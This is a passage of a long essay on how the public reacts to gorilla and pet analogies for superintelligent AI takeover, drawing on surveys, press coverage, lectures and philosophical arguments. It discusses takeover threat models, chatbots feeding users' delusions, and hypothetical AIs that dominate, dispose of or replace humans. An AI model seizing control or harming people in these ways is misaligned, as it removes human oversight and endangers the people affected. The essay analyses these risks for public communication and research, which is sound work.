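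This can be consistent with the finding that humanlike wording makes no difference, because the two studies changed different things and asked different questions. Replacing "think" with a more technical phrase leaves the facts of an article unchanged. The companion video had a whole section presenting language models as potential social partners, and the survey then asked about minds, which the video had described. The wording study asked about jobs, blame and safety testing, which have less to do with whether AI has a mind.

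The companion result is somewhat encouraging for people who use the gorilla comparison. A few minutes of video led ordinary Americans to attribute more of a mind to AI, and a being that has intentions can have intentions that conflict with ours. But in Cheng and colleagues' data, people who described AI in warmer and more humanlike terms also tended to trust it more. Persuading people that AI has a mind could therefore make them more likely to believe that AI will take control, but less likely to believe that the result will be bad. Someone who thinks of AI as a friend, for example, may not feel very threatened by the idea of living as its pet.

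### Designing a test with gorillas

None of these experiments used an animal to stand for the audience, so none shows that the gorilla comparison raises concern, reassures people or backfires. They can still help a researcher decide how large an effect to look for. The large crime experiment is compatible with an effect of about 5 percentage points from one word, and FrameWorks' published effects, for whole messages, are mostly between 2% and 7%. An animal comparison of a sentence or two could have a larger effect if people depend on metaphors for unfamiliar subjects, but it would be rash to plan on that.

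An experiment could test both the gorilla comparison and its position with three groups: one that reads a warning beginning with the comparison, one that reads the same warning ending with it, and one that reads the warning without it. Each group would need about 1,560 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who are worried. The total would be nearly 4,700 people, fewer than took part in FrameWorks' three surveys.

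The researcher should also ask what people want done, since the beast and virus metaphors seemed to change that. Some people might respond to the gorilla comparison by wanting to ban superintelligence. Others might want to make sure it is kind, just as a gorilla's best hope is a well-run reserve. These groups could report the same level of concern but vote for opposite policies.

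## Reactions to the idea of living as pets

In early 2015 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that a future run by machines would be "scary and very bad for people". By June he found the same prospect comforting, and told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, "We want to be the family pet." Some of the journalists, bloggers and forum users who reacted to him liked the idea too. This shows that some people read the comparison as benign, but not how common that reading is, because these reactions come from people who chose to post something, mostly on technology sites.

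### Why Wozniak stopped worrying

In the earlier interview, Wozniak predicted that machines would think faster than people and "get rid of the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently. According to ITPro's *Wozniak*, he decided to be nice to his own dog because he thought smart machines might one day treat him as a pet. Trusted Reviews' *Apple’s Steve Wozniak* covers the same interview, in which he wondered whether humans would end up as gods, family pets or ants, so even when he was frightened, he could imagine a worse outcome than living as a pet.

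In Austin, Steve Wozniak gave three reasons for becoming more optimistic. IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* quotes him as saying that machines smarter than us will "realise they need us". Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reports the other two. Wozniak said that by the time machines are in charge, hundreds of years from now, they will know that they have to preserve nature, which includes humans. He also said they will help us because we made them, which makes us "the gods originally".

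These reasons are weak. A few months earlier, Wozniak had expected machines to get rid of humans because companies would not need people. Humans know that nature matters and have still destroyed a great deal of it, and preserving a species is a much smaller commitment than looking after each of its members. His point about makers identifies a real difference from the gorillas' case, but someone would have to build gratitude into the machines, and he did not explain why anyone should expect that.

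All three reasons concern whether machines would keep humans. None supports the idea that a pet's life is good, which Wozniak seems to have assumed.

His views also changed more than once. Cult of Mac's *Woz* reports that he had already told a business congress in 2011 that humans would become "the dogs of the house" and have "the easy life", although he added that nobody would ever be able to turn the machines off. His fear in early 2015 therefore interrupted an optimism that went back to at least 2011. In 2017 GeekWire quoted him as worrying about lost jobs but not about machines becoming our masters. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing large language models, but he said he feared misuse and not AI itself, according to Fortune (2023).

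Then, in October 2025, Wozniak signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. He may have changed his mind about pets again, or he may have signed for other reasons. Either way, he had once welcomed life as a pet and now supported what many people who use the gorilla comparison want. Researchers therefore could not assume that a survey respondent who finds an animal comparison benign would oppose a ban.

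### A warning in one outlet, good news in another

Outlets disagreed about whether Wozniak's Austin speech was a warning or good news. *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (Griffin, 2015) presented it as a warning in the headline and first sentence, then explained that Wozniak thought the outcome would be good for us. IBTimes UK added "in a good way" to its headline and called life as pets a future to look forward to. Earlier that year, ITPro had summed up an interview with Wozniak as "bad news for humans". In June, its article *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* described the robots as "benevolent to humanity".

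The same thing had happened at ProMat 2015, a trade show in Chicago. DC Velocity (2015) reported that Wozniak had warned of AI's potentially destructive power and said people could become the "family pet to the machines". The Fabricator, apparently covering the same conversation, reported him musing that people want to be "a well-taken-care-of dog". He may well have said both. A journalist who thinks being a pet is obviously bad will hear a warning in either remark, and an editor who wants clicks has another reason to print "warns".

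Neowin's *Apple co-founder* confused a reassurance with a warning when it credited Wozniak with saying that robots would treat humans like "pet Labradors". Snyder attributes that remark to Elon Musk, who made it in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, Musk says that superintelligence may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that we would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". He presented the Labrador as the best of several bad outcomes, but Neowin left out the others.

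### People who liked the idea, and what put some of them off

Neowin's writer thought that becoming a pet "sounds awful at first" but was "a pretty good outcome" considering the alternative. The writer might mean that they would enjoy the life, or only that it is better than extinction.

Others were keener on the idea. In 2011, Cavalli wrote on a gaming site, in *Robot Uprising Imminent, Somewhat Pleasant, Claims Apple Co-Founder*, that there was "something comforting" in such a pleasant forecast. One reader looked forward to watching television and playing perfect video games while robots did the work, but another thought obsolescence was not really better than death. On the Apple news site MacDailyNews, someone wrote of the machines, "if they treat us like our 2 cats are treated, bring it on!"

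A few comments on MacDailyNews reversed the roles of pet and owner. One said that the cats had won, because they do nothing while humans act as their pets. Another said that dogs have owners but cats have staff. These jokes are old, and nobody makes them about gorillas, but they contradict the assumption behind every animal comparison, that humans control what happens to the animal.

Residua's *Humans as Robots' Pets* (2015), a short essay published the day Snyder's article appeared, describes the comments beneath the many stories about Wozniak and reports that young people were mostly happy with the prospect of becoming pets. It is the only source that offers anything like a count, but the count is poor. The essay doesn't say how many comments there were or how the commenters' ages were known, and it uses the comments to complain that modern parents already raise their children as pets.

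Most of these people were also responding to Wozniak, who had told them the future would be pleasant. The reaction of someone who heard the comparison from a pessimist is better evidence of how people take a warning. TwilightVulpine, a commenter in a forum thread about a poll on AI's risks, was answering the line that we will be well-cared-for pets if we're lucky, "but what kind of existence is that?" The commenter replied, "Sounds pretty good actually," explaining that it would be better than fending for ourselves in an uncaring world and might free people to look for their own meaning instead of competing to get by. TwilightVulpine worried instead that corporations would keep the benefits of AI and leave everyone else to starve. People who use the comparison as a warning should fear that it will make the future sound appealing, as it did here, though this is only one person's reaction.

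Some people liked the idea less once they thought about what owners do to pets. A reader of Cavalli's article joked that being a pet might not be terrible for someone chosen as a breeding stud, then realized that people often breed animals by artificial insemination and asked to join the "Anti-Machine Revolution". On MacDailyNews, a remark that a visit to the vet was not to be trusted immediately followed the enthusiasm about cats. Some commenters in Residua's essay mentioned neutering and boring food but still found the leisure attractive.

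Breeding also came up in Musk's interview. After someone observed that a Labrador is "like the friendliest creature", the talk turned to machines that would get rid of violent humans and keep and breed the docile ones. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*, attributes that idea to Tyson. It follows naturally from the comparison, since people bred dogs to be friendly.

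HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* also raises the owner's power to kill a pet. The writer is "all in favour" of Wozniak's future if it works out, but then tells a story about Peg Leg, a sheep that his girlfriend was fond of as a child. Her father killed it and served it for dinner, and didn't tell her until years later. The girl thought of the sheep as something like a pet, but her father treated it as livestock, and his view decided whether it lived.

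These examples suggest that people who hear the word "pet" think first of comfort, and only later, if at all, of breeding, vets and slaughter. A speaker who wants the comparison to alarm people could mention those straight away, but it is unknown whether that would work on anyone who was not already joking.

### A choice of five pets

In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London on February 3, Matt Jones (2026) presents the comfort of a pet's life as a warning. Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, begins with his two dogs, who have good food, healthcare, toys and affection and do no work. In his account, some of their wolf ancestors lingered by choice near human campfires for the warmth and scraps, and over generations they traded freedom for security. He asks where the campfires of AI are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

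He then describes five kinds of life and asks, "Which of these lives would you choose?"

| Animal | What life with AI would be like | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | AI orders the groceries, spots illness before there are symptoms and arranges company | People stop providing for themselves and have fewer choices |
| Cat | AI helps but does not supervise, and people can refuse it or leave | None given |
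| Reptile | People choose freely within an environment that AI has structured | The designer sets the boundaries |
| Bird | People stay creative and intelligent | The system is a cage, too rigid to adapt to them |
| Fish | AI engineers the whole environment | People stay healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong |

Jones argues that domestication is dangerous because it "arrives with comfort, care, and convenience", so people have no moment to resist. His main example is technology that monitors older people at home. Sensors track their movements, detect falls and call for help, which reassures their families. But the system also defines what counts as healthy behavior. As an alternative, he describes a Swansea project that gave older people the data from their own homes as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-written stories, and let them interpret it themselves.

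None of this requires superintelligence, and Jones says that the vision of a superintelligent takeover distracts from more immediate dangers such as deepfakes, disinformation and the loss of trust in everyday life. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments give little support to that claim. Unlike the gorillas in Russell's comparison, Jones's listeners can still refuse to become pets, and he ends by urging them to become "re-wilders" who accept some inefficiency in return for making their own choices. In the last lecture of the series, *Forging Better Futures for You and AI* (June 2026), he proposes to turn his audience away from the story of AI as an overlord, and considers devices modeled partly on pets, which would put AI, rather than people, in the animal's place.

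Gresham College's text of the lecture does not record a vote or any answers from the audience about which animal they would choose, and the question session went online as a separate video. A show of hands would have separated people who want comfort from people who want a way out, because the dog has more comfort and the cat has more chance to leave. It would not have shown whether they found either life acceptable, because Jones offers his alternative to all five only at the end, and someone who would hate to be any kind of pet could still have picked the cat.

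### Whether a kind master is still a master

The cat in Jones's lecture can go hunting at night because its owner has fitted a flap in the back door and leaves it unlocked. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to a pet's dependence on its owner's choices, however well the owner behaves. He starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that computers might keep us as pets if we are lucky, and objects that we would have to rely on luck.

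His argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the republican theory of freedom. In this theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning at will and without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. The stronger party dominates the weaker even if it never uses this power. A dog whose owner has never locked the door is still dominated, because the owner could lock it at any time.

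Sparrow argues that humans would be unfree under even the kindest superintelligence, because it could interfere in their choices whenever it liked and they could not stop it. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should question whether to research AI at all.

Sparrow considers two obvious replies. One is that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interests, as a good government does, so its power would not be arbitrary. He answers that citizens can contest what a government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow it.

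The other reply is that engineers might build an AI that is certain never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this pushes intuitions about freedom to their limits, but he still thinks we would be dominated as long as the AI could harm us if it wanted to. To be free, we would need an AI that could not act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Trying might make things worse by locking in a mistaken idea of human interests forever.

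Pettit's definition of freedom alone probably would not persuade someone like TwilightVulpine. A pet is unfree by that definition, but a person who values comfort more than freedom can accept that and ask why it matters. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets, so on his view very large benefits could outweigh freedom.

Sparrow's description of daily life has a better chance of persuading people who want comfort, because the life he describes is uncomfortable. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", under which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that humans would fail it. They would work to please the AI, as dogs and cats work to please us, and would find it hard to plan while wondering how their superiors might react.

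People who care only about comfort should also care how long the kindness will last. If an owner who treats humans perfectly has a 2% chance each year of losing interest in them, the chance that the good life lasts 50 years is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it is about 95%. For people who care only about comfort, the owner's unchecked power matters in the first case and hardly at all in the second. For Sparrow, it matters equally in both, and would still matter if the chance were zero. Their real disagreement is about whether unchecked power matters even when the kindness is certain to last, and facts about AI cannot settle that.

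TwilightVulpine's comment also complicates the choice between comfort and freedom, because the commenter wants people to be free to find their own meaning and thinks the need to earn a living prevents this. Sparrow would call this negative liberty, the view that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. He thinks his argument has been neglected because that view is popular. But Sparrow himself points out that an employee who fears dismissal is also under someone's power. To such an employee, a generous AI may look like a better master than their employer. The strongest answer is that employees, unlike pets, can resign, join a union or go to court.

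### Whether there would be any pets

The objections discussed so far, from neutering to domination, assume that AI would keep humans as pets. A separate objection is that it would not. Both are replies to Wozniak, so they are easy to confuse, but they should persuade different people. Sparrow may move someone who thinks AI would be a kind owner but has never thought about what it means to have an owner. Someone who would happily live like a cat needs a reason to doubt that AI would keep humans as pets at all.

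HuffPost UK's article contains both objections. Peg Leg's fate makes dependence look dangerous, and the author's closing guess that machine intelligence is probably "of the cool, pragmatic variety" is a reason to doubt that machines would be fond of us.

The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The AI would probably find it easier, the essay says, to take humans apart for materials than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever they built next. It answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by noting that horse numbers collapsed after the invention of the car, and that people leave cows in one piece largely because they cannot yet reassemble the parts into anything more useful.

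Wozniak thought machines would keep humans because humans made them, but according to this argument, humans are in danger because they can make such machines. The argument is not conclusive. Owners who don't want puppies have the dog neutered instead of killing it, and a superintelligence could presumably stop people from building a rival by taking away their computer chips. That might take very little effort, but the superintelligence would have to care about humans at least slightly to make even a small effort, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

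A survey could separate the objections by asking how good life would be under an AI that looked after people as a devoted owner looks after a dog, and how likely an AI in control would be to treat them that way. The question YouGov asked in Britain is close to the second.

Speakers also have to choose between two objections when a listener says that life as a pet sounds fine. They can point out that owners control their pets' medical care, breeding and freedom to leave the house, which keeps the comparison intact. If they instead say that AI would kill everyone, they replace the comparison with a warning about extinction.

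## Reactions to the example of gorillas and other surviving animals

Speakers who mention gorillas rather than pets avoid suggesting a life of comfort, but they invite a different reassuring reply. Humans almost wiped out the mountain gorilla and now protect it, so a listener may see a powerful species that learned to care about a weaker one. This listener accepts that AI will control what happens to humans and rejects only the conclusion that the result will be bad.

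The objection could leave a listener less worried than before. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that AI takes control and a 50% chance that it would then treat humans badly, which makes the overall chance of bad treatment 20%. A speaker's gorilla comparison raises the first figure to 60%, but also reminds the listener of gorilla reserves, which lowers the second to 25%. The overall chance falls to 15%, even though the listener now thinks AI is more likely to take control.

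Elon Musk has used apes both to warn about AI and to explain why he expected one AI to spare humans. In an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into very small habitats. Later, in April 2023, he told Fox News that he planned to build TruthGPT, an AI that would try to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He expected it to spare humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. He said humans could hunt down every chimpanzee, but "we're actually glad that they exist".

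Two outlets that covered the second remark did not seem reassured by it. Man of Many called the analogy "somewhat weird". ForkLog followed it with the accusation that Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, had treated its test monkeys cruelly. The accusation is a fair reply to Musk's reasoning, since people also experiment on primates because they find them interesting.

In *Can We Really Control AI?*, the information scientist Chirag Shah warns about AI by retelling Russell's gorilla problem and says that conservation brought mountain gorillas back from near extinction in the 1980s to around 1,000. For Shah, this shows that gorillas survive only if humans decide that they should. Musk and Shah agree that humans have protected apes, but Musk takes comfort from this, while Shah worries that the apes have no say in it.

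Nobody seems to have put the conservation objection to Russell himself in a published interview, debate or review. The closest exchange came in early 2020, when Woodson interviewed Russell for the Carnegie Council. Russell described Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live alongside far more capable AIs and feel somewhat useless. Woodson said this at least sounded better than AI destroying the world. Russell agreed and did not argue that a caring AI was impossible, but he asked whether people want the human race to be like children whose parents decide when they should tie their own shoelaces.

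### Which gorillas, and since when

The conservation objection is about mountain gorillas. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Census Results Announced* (2019) gives the official total of 1,063, which combines 604 from a 2015–2016 survey in the Virunga mountains with 459 from a 2018 survey in Uganda's Bwindi forest and the neighboring Sarambwe reserve. That was still the official total in October 2026, when a Ugandan official said a new census showed growth but the final results were not ready, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

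How much mountain gorillas have recovered depends on the starting figure. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) reports that the population more than tripled from about 300 in 1990. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) gives a low point of just under 620 in the 1980s, which makes the rise a little over 70%. The figure of 300 may cover only one of the two areas where they live, in which case comparing it with 1,063 exaggerates the recovery.

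Better counting also explains part of the increase. The Virunga total rose from 480 in 2010 to 604, which the Max Planck Society's *Number of wild mountain gorillas exceeds 1000* attributes to both improved methods and real growth. In Bwindi, according to The Conversation's *We don’t know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*, survey teams swept the whole forest once in 2011 and twice in 2018. The earlier survey could more easily have missed gorillas.

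Most gorillas are western lowland gorillas, not mountain gorillas. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) estimates from surveys between 2003 and 2013 that there were 361,900 western lowland gorillas, close to 99% of all gorillas, and that their population was shrinking by 2.7% a year. That is a loss of nearly 9,800 animals in one year, about nine times the total number of mountain gorillas. If the decline has continued at the same rate since 2013, about 250,000 western lowland gorillas remain.

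Daniel, the radio listener who thought of wardens guarding gorillas, was picturing an unusual case, since about 80% of the great apes in the survey region live outside protected areas, according to the University of Stirling's *Study reveals greater ape population than predicted* (2018).

Grauer's gorillas live in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups in mining camps hunted them for meat during the civil war. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre et al., 2016) estimated that their number had fallen from 16,900 before the war to 3,800. Later surveys found more of them, and Senckenberg now puts the number at just under 7,000 and the decline at roughly 60% over about 20 years. The new estimate is almost double the 2016 one because the surveys were better, not because the population had grown.

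The fourth population, the Cross River gorilla of Nigeria and Cameroon, has roughly 250 mature members, according to Mongabay's *World Gorilla Day* (2025). A genetic study, *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations*, estimates that its decline began about 300 years ago, though with very wide margins of error.

A speaker or a skeptic can support quite different conclusions with accurate figures:

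| Gorillas | Period | What happened | What a listener may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | Since the 1980s | Rose by over 70% | A powerful species can learn to care |
| Mountain | Since around the turn of the 19th century | Recovery score of 25%, where 100% is full recovery | Protection has repaired only part of the damage |
| Grauer's | Past 20 years or so | Fell by about 60% | Protection fails when people are at war |
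| Grauer's, in two community-run areas | Past 20 years | Stayed fairly stable | People living nearby can protect gorillas even in a troubled country |
| Western lowland | Surveys of 2003–2013 | Fell by 2.7% a year | Humans are still harming most gorillas |
| Cross River | About 300 years | Fell to roughly 250 adults | The harm can start long before anyone thinks of conservation |

The recovery scores come from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which compares a species today with a healthy population throughout its former range. Grauer's gorillas outnumber mountain gorillas more than six to one but score only 15%, because the score also depends on how much of their range they still occupy and whether they can play their natural role there.

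The most defensible summary for a speaker is that humans have greatly reduced most gorilla populations and reversed the decline of one small one. It is longer than "humans wiped out the gorillas" or "humans saved the gorillas", but a well-informed listener cannot show that it is wrong.

### What the gorillas' safety depends on

Mountain gorillas owe their recovery partly to luck. Liz Williamson, a primatologist who worked on the official assessments, points out in *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* that hunters do not seek them for meat, while the meat trade is driving the decline of Grauer's gorillas nearby.

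The gorillas' protection can also lapse. In 2007, people massacred at least ten mountain gorillas in Congo's Virunga National Park. Rebels then occupied part of the park for more than a year, and the rangers had to leave. Williamson and her colleagues had been considering moving mountain gorillas to a lower category of risk, and they put it off until 2018. Senckenberg warns that the recent gains could quickly disappear without continued protection. If humans depended on an AI in the same way, they would have to worry about its conflicts with other AIs as well as its attitude to humans.

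Money is one reason people protect the gorillas. The Ugandan official told Xinhua that communities near the parks receive a share of what tourists pay, which encourages them to see gorillas as a source of income. This weakens the case that humans have simply learned to care, and an AI would have no obvious use for tourists' money. But money does not explain everything, since many donors to gorilla charities will never profit from gorillas.

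The recovery of mountain gorillas also counts against one version of the warning. The speaker in the Big Think video says that gorillas can apparently save their species only by conspiring against humans, which they cannot do. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous without any conspiracy. The speaker could reply that the gorillas have not saved themselves, since humans protect them and could stop at any time.

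Even successful protection limits the gorillas' future. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reports that the population in Bwindi is growing but its forest is not. An official table published by CMS, the international convention on migratory species, lists 800 square kilometers of habitat for mountain gorillas, about 0.0005% of the Earth's land. An optimist can conclude that a species needs very little generosity from its protector to survive, while a pessimist can cite the same figure as evidence of how little a protected species receives.

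### The answer about horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer both the conservation objection and a similar one about horses in an online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the conservation objection as a hope they have heard, which suggests that people do raise it, though it doesn't show how often.

Someone might expect humans to survive becoming unnecessary because horses still exist, even though cars made most of them unnecessary. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. An equivalent fall in today's human population would mean more than six billion fewer people, which they say would be the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity.

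The figure alone does not show how the horses disappeared. Horses often live for 25 years or more, so a decline over several decades could come largely from owners breeding fewer of them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a massive rise in deaths but do not say how many horses owners killed. For humans, a slaughter would be vastly different from a long fall in births, though few people would find even the fall in births reassuring if a machine had imposed it.

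They then ask why any horses remained. Some were still useful for farm work or sport, and others belonged to people who loved them. If there had been artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate, they argue, even fewer real ones would be left. Mountain gorillas partly fit this pattern, since they are useful for tourism and many people are fond of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares then apply this to humans in three steps:

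1. Humans will survive a superintelligence only if they are useful to it or it cares about them.
2. They will not stay useful, because a superintelligence could rearrange their matter and energy into something that serves its purposes better.
3. It is unlikely to care about them even a little if companies race to build it.

The example of horses supports the first step and shows how a new technology can end an animal's usefulness. It does not support the third step, because it concerns what humans feel about horses. An audience persuaded by the example may not notice that the conclusion depends on a separate claim about what AI will want.

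### Whether AI would care about humans

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the third step mainly by arguing that a superintelligence would end up with strange, complicated desires unlike human ones. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they argue that the human wish to preserve nature is an odd accident, and that expecting AI to share it is wishful thinking. As early evidence that AI develops unintended drives, they cite cases of AI psychosis, in which chatbots appear to feed their users' delusions. Those cases show that an AI can behave in harmful ways its makers did not want, but they are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would not care about people at all.

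Some people object that human kindness to gorillas, such as conservation, is weak evidence of how AI will treat us. Their objection also applies to the gorilla comparison itself, which uses human cruelty to gorillas as evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection while granting that an AI would want to preserve things as humans do. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed, and some would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. People might also alter the species they preserved. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out, so people with the technology might redesign the flies to cause less pain. An AI that found some human states of mind equally horrible might preserve humans but remove their capacity for loneliness, or for music.

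*Moral extension risk* describes a related danger from an AI that wants to do good. If the AI believed it could create beings whose lives were worth vastly more than ours, it might think any delay was wrong, and it would have little reason to keep humans and improve them gradually. The essay acknowledges that harming existing people may be much harder to justify than failing to create better successors. Conservationists mostly accept something similar, since few would kill the last gorillas to make room for a more intelligent species of ape.

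In the discussion of *Are We Their Chimps?*, an online post about how a superintelligence might see humanity, one participant cited Jane Goodall, who devoted her life to chimpanzees, as a reason to expect some care from a superintelligence. Another replied that Goodall's intelligence did not explain her devotion, because the best mathematicians do not reliably become conservationists. This critic added that people would happily trade the welfare of chimpanzees for other things they want, so an AI with human priorities would still be bad for humans.

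The first participant answered that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, whereas a superintelligence might have attention for much more. That could be true, but having more attention would not by itself make an AI want to use it for humans. The AI could also pursue many more projects that have nothing to do with humans.

The critic also objected that humans will build AI, whereas humans themselves evolved from an ape ancestor. The defender saw this as a reason for hope. Humans share about 98% of their DNA with chimpanzees, the defender said, and a large part of what forms an AI may also come from humans, though by then other AIs might have generated much of its training data.

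The most serious reply to the gorilla comparison is that humans train AI, whereas gorillas had no chance to teach the first humans anything. Developers train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments for protecting the weak, and then train it to behave well. But human writing also includes accounts of slaughterhouses and massacres, and an AI that has learned what kindness is might not be kind, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Training could make AI care about humans in a way that evolution never made humans care about gorillas, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

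People also disagree about how much an AI would need to care about humans. If a superintelligence could preserve humanity using a tiny share of its resources, even a slight preference for doing so might save us, as a slight human preference saved some of the horses. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that for humans to flourish, AI would have to care about them "at least a little", but they deny that this would happen without a deliberate and difficult effort. No one can settle this dispute with facts about gorillas or horses, because it is about how training shapes an AI's goals.

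### Rewording the example

People who like the ape comparison have suggested ways to make the bad ending clearer. One proposal is to rewrite the AI Impacts caption about the orangutan with a stick, which its critic found so abstract that aliens might have written it. The new version uses chimpanzees, which are more familiar and more closely related to humans. According to this version, chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than we are, but our intelligence lets us destroy their habitats or put them in zoos. This is followed by the question of whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

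This question makes listeners judge the outcome, which the original did not. They can answer yes, which works against the speaker. Someone who knows about mountain gorillas may say that apes do well once humans decide to protect them, and someone who enjoys zoos may think of regular meals and veterinary care. Destroyed habitats are a safer example than zoos because listeners are less likely to mistake them for care.

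The new question also leaves out a useful reminder that people are choosing to build AI. AI Impacts had included it by asking whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The critic thought that question needlessly hypothetical, but one reader of the proposal found it much more direct. Another expected some people to call it silly, since orangutans cannot invent anything. A speaker could keep both ideas by describing what humans have done to chimpanzees and then adding that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can decide not to build their successors.

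Other writers have chosen animals whose fate is less reassuring. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* imagines that earlier animals could have stopped humans from becoming so intelligent, or made sure that humans valued their welfare. They might then have prevented factory farming and deforestation. This version directly addresses the conservation objection, because farm animals survive in huge numbers but many live badly. It also proposes either preventing superintelligence or making sure that it values human welfare.

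A comparison with farm animals could make a listener who eats meat feel accused and start defending farming instead of thinking about AI. Someone who believes that farmers treat their animals well could find the comparison reassuring. *Quick pig-based intuition pump on superintelligence* uses pigs to ask how humans already connect intelligence with moral consideration, and says that it is not about what AI might do to people. It may therefore leave readers more worried about pigs than about themselves.

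No one appears to have tested any of these rewordings on the public. The chimpanzee version is, by its author's own account, based on instinct and conversations. A drama teacher who read it guessed that only about 10 of the 100 people he regularly meets would understand such explanations in 20 seconds. His guess is a useful warning about jargon.

A researcher could test the conservation objection using only true facts. Everyone would read the same gorilla warning. One group would then learn that mountain gorillas have recovered, a second that Grauer's gorillas have declined, and a third would learn nothing more. Each person would then rate how good or bad life under a superintelligence would be. If the first group's ratings were no better than the third's, speakers would have little reason to avoid the gorilla example for fear of this objection. If the first group's ratings were much better,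 speakers would do well to mention the decline of Grauer's gorillas before a skeptic brings up the recovery of mountain gorillas.

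## Whether the warning sounds like science fiction

A listener who thinks of gorilla reserves at least accepts that AI could end up in charge. Another may not accept even that, because they have only seen machines rule over people in films. Campaigners who fear this reaction are making two claims: that comparing humans to gorillas or pets reminds people of science fiction, and that this makes them dismiss the warning. No study appears to have tested the first claim. Several have looked at how films relate to opinions of AI, and they give little support to the idea that films make people dismiss the danger.

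In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says that when the institute started talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it, the killer robot from the film series. A profile of Stuart Russell in Air Mail suggests that Hollywood may have "lulled us" into treating runaway machines as fiction, or that people may have had no room in their minds for one more apocalypse.

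The warning has entered politics despite sounding like a film. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticize much of the research on existential risk, say that takeover scenarios may sound like the plot of a blockbuster, but note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. However, politicians hear such warnings from scientists and advisers, unlike most of the public.

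### Whether animals bring films to mind

The evidence that animal comparisons evoke fiction consists mostly of remarks by journalists. In *Steve Wozniak welcomes his robot overlords*, Boxall called the future in which humans are the family dog a "sci-fi world" and joked that the robots would not incinerate us with lasers. But robots running the world would probably have reminded him of films even if Wozniak had never mentioned a dog. Boxall also wrote that the robots would be in control "but not in a bad, Terminator-style way", and the dog was what made Wozniak's future different from the one in that film.

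Some films show humans living rather like pets or livestock. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest about the future of AI and robots. One student feared that robots would do everything for us and leave people sitting at home all day "like in WALL-E", an animated film in which machines look after humans who have almost forgotten how to walk. Another, asked to imagine a very negative future, answered "Like the Matrix!" In that film, machines keep people in pods and draw energy from their bodies, which is closer to farming than to keeping pets.

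These students started with AI, not an animal comparison, and thought of the films. A gorilla comparison might bring the same films to mind, but it could also make people think less of fiction, because what humans did to gorillas really happened. Slate Star Codex's impression that Russell's book makes the risk sound less weird fits the second possibility, though it concerns the whole book, not just the gorilla comparison.

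### How often people object that it is only fiction

People who reject a warning about AI rarely mention films when they explain why. In the Rethink Priorities study, 2.9% of objectors called the fear science fiction or blamed films for it. That was about ten people, or 0.9% of the whole sample. One of them wrote that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies".

The true share could be higher, because people may reject a warning for sounding like a film without saying so. The extinction statement also describes no scene, whereas saying that humans will live like gorillas invites listeners to picture machines in charge.

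Films come up more often when researchers ask what people associate with AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey in which 1,936 American adults said what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, mentioned the Terminator films or Skynet, the computer system in those films that tries to wipe out humanity, while 554 mentioned robots in general.

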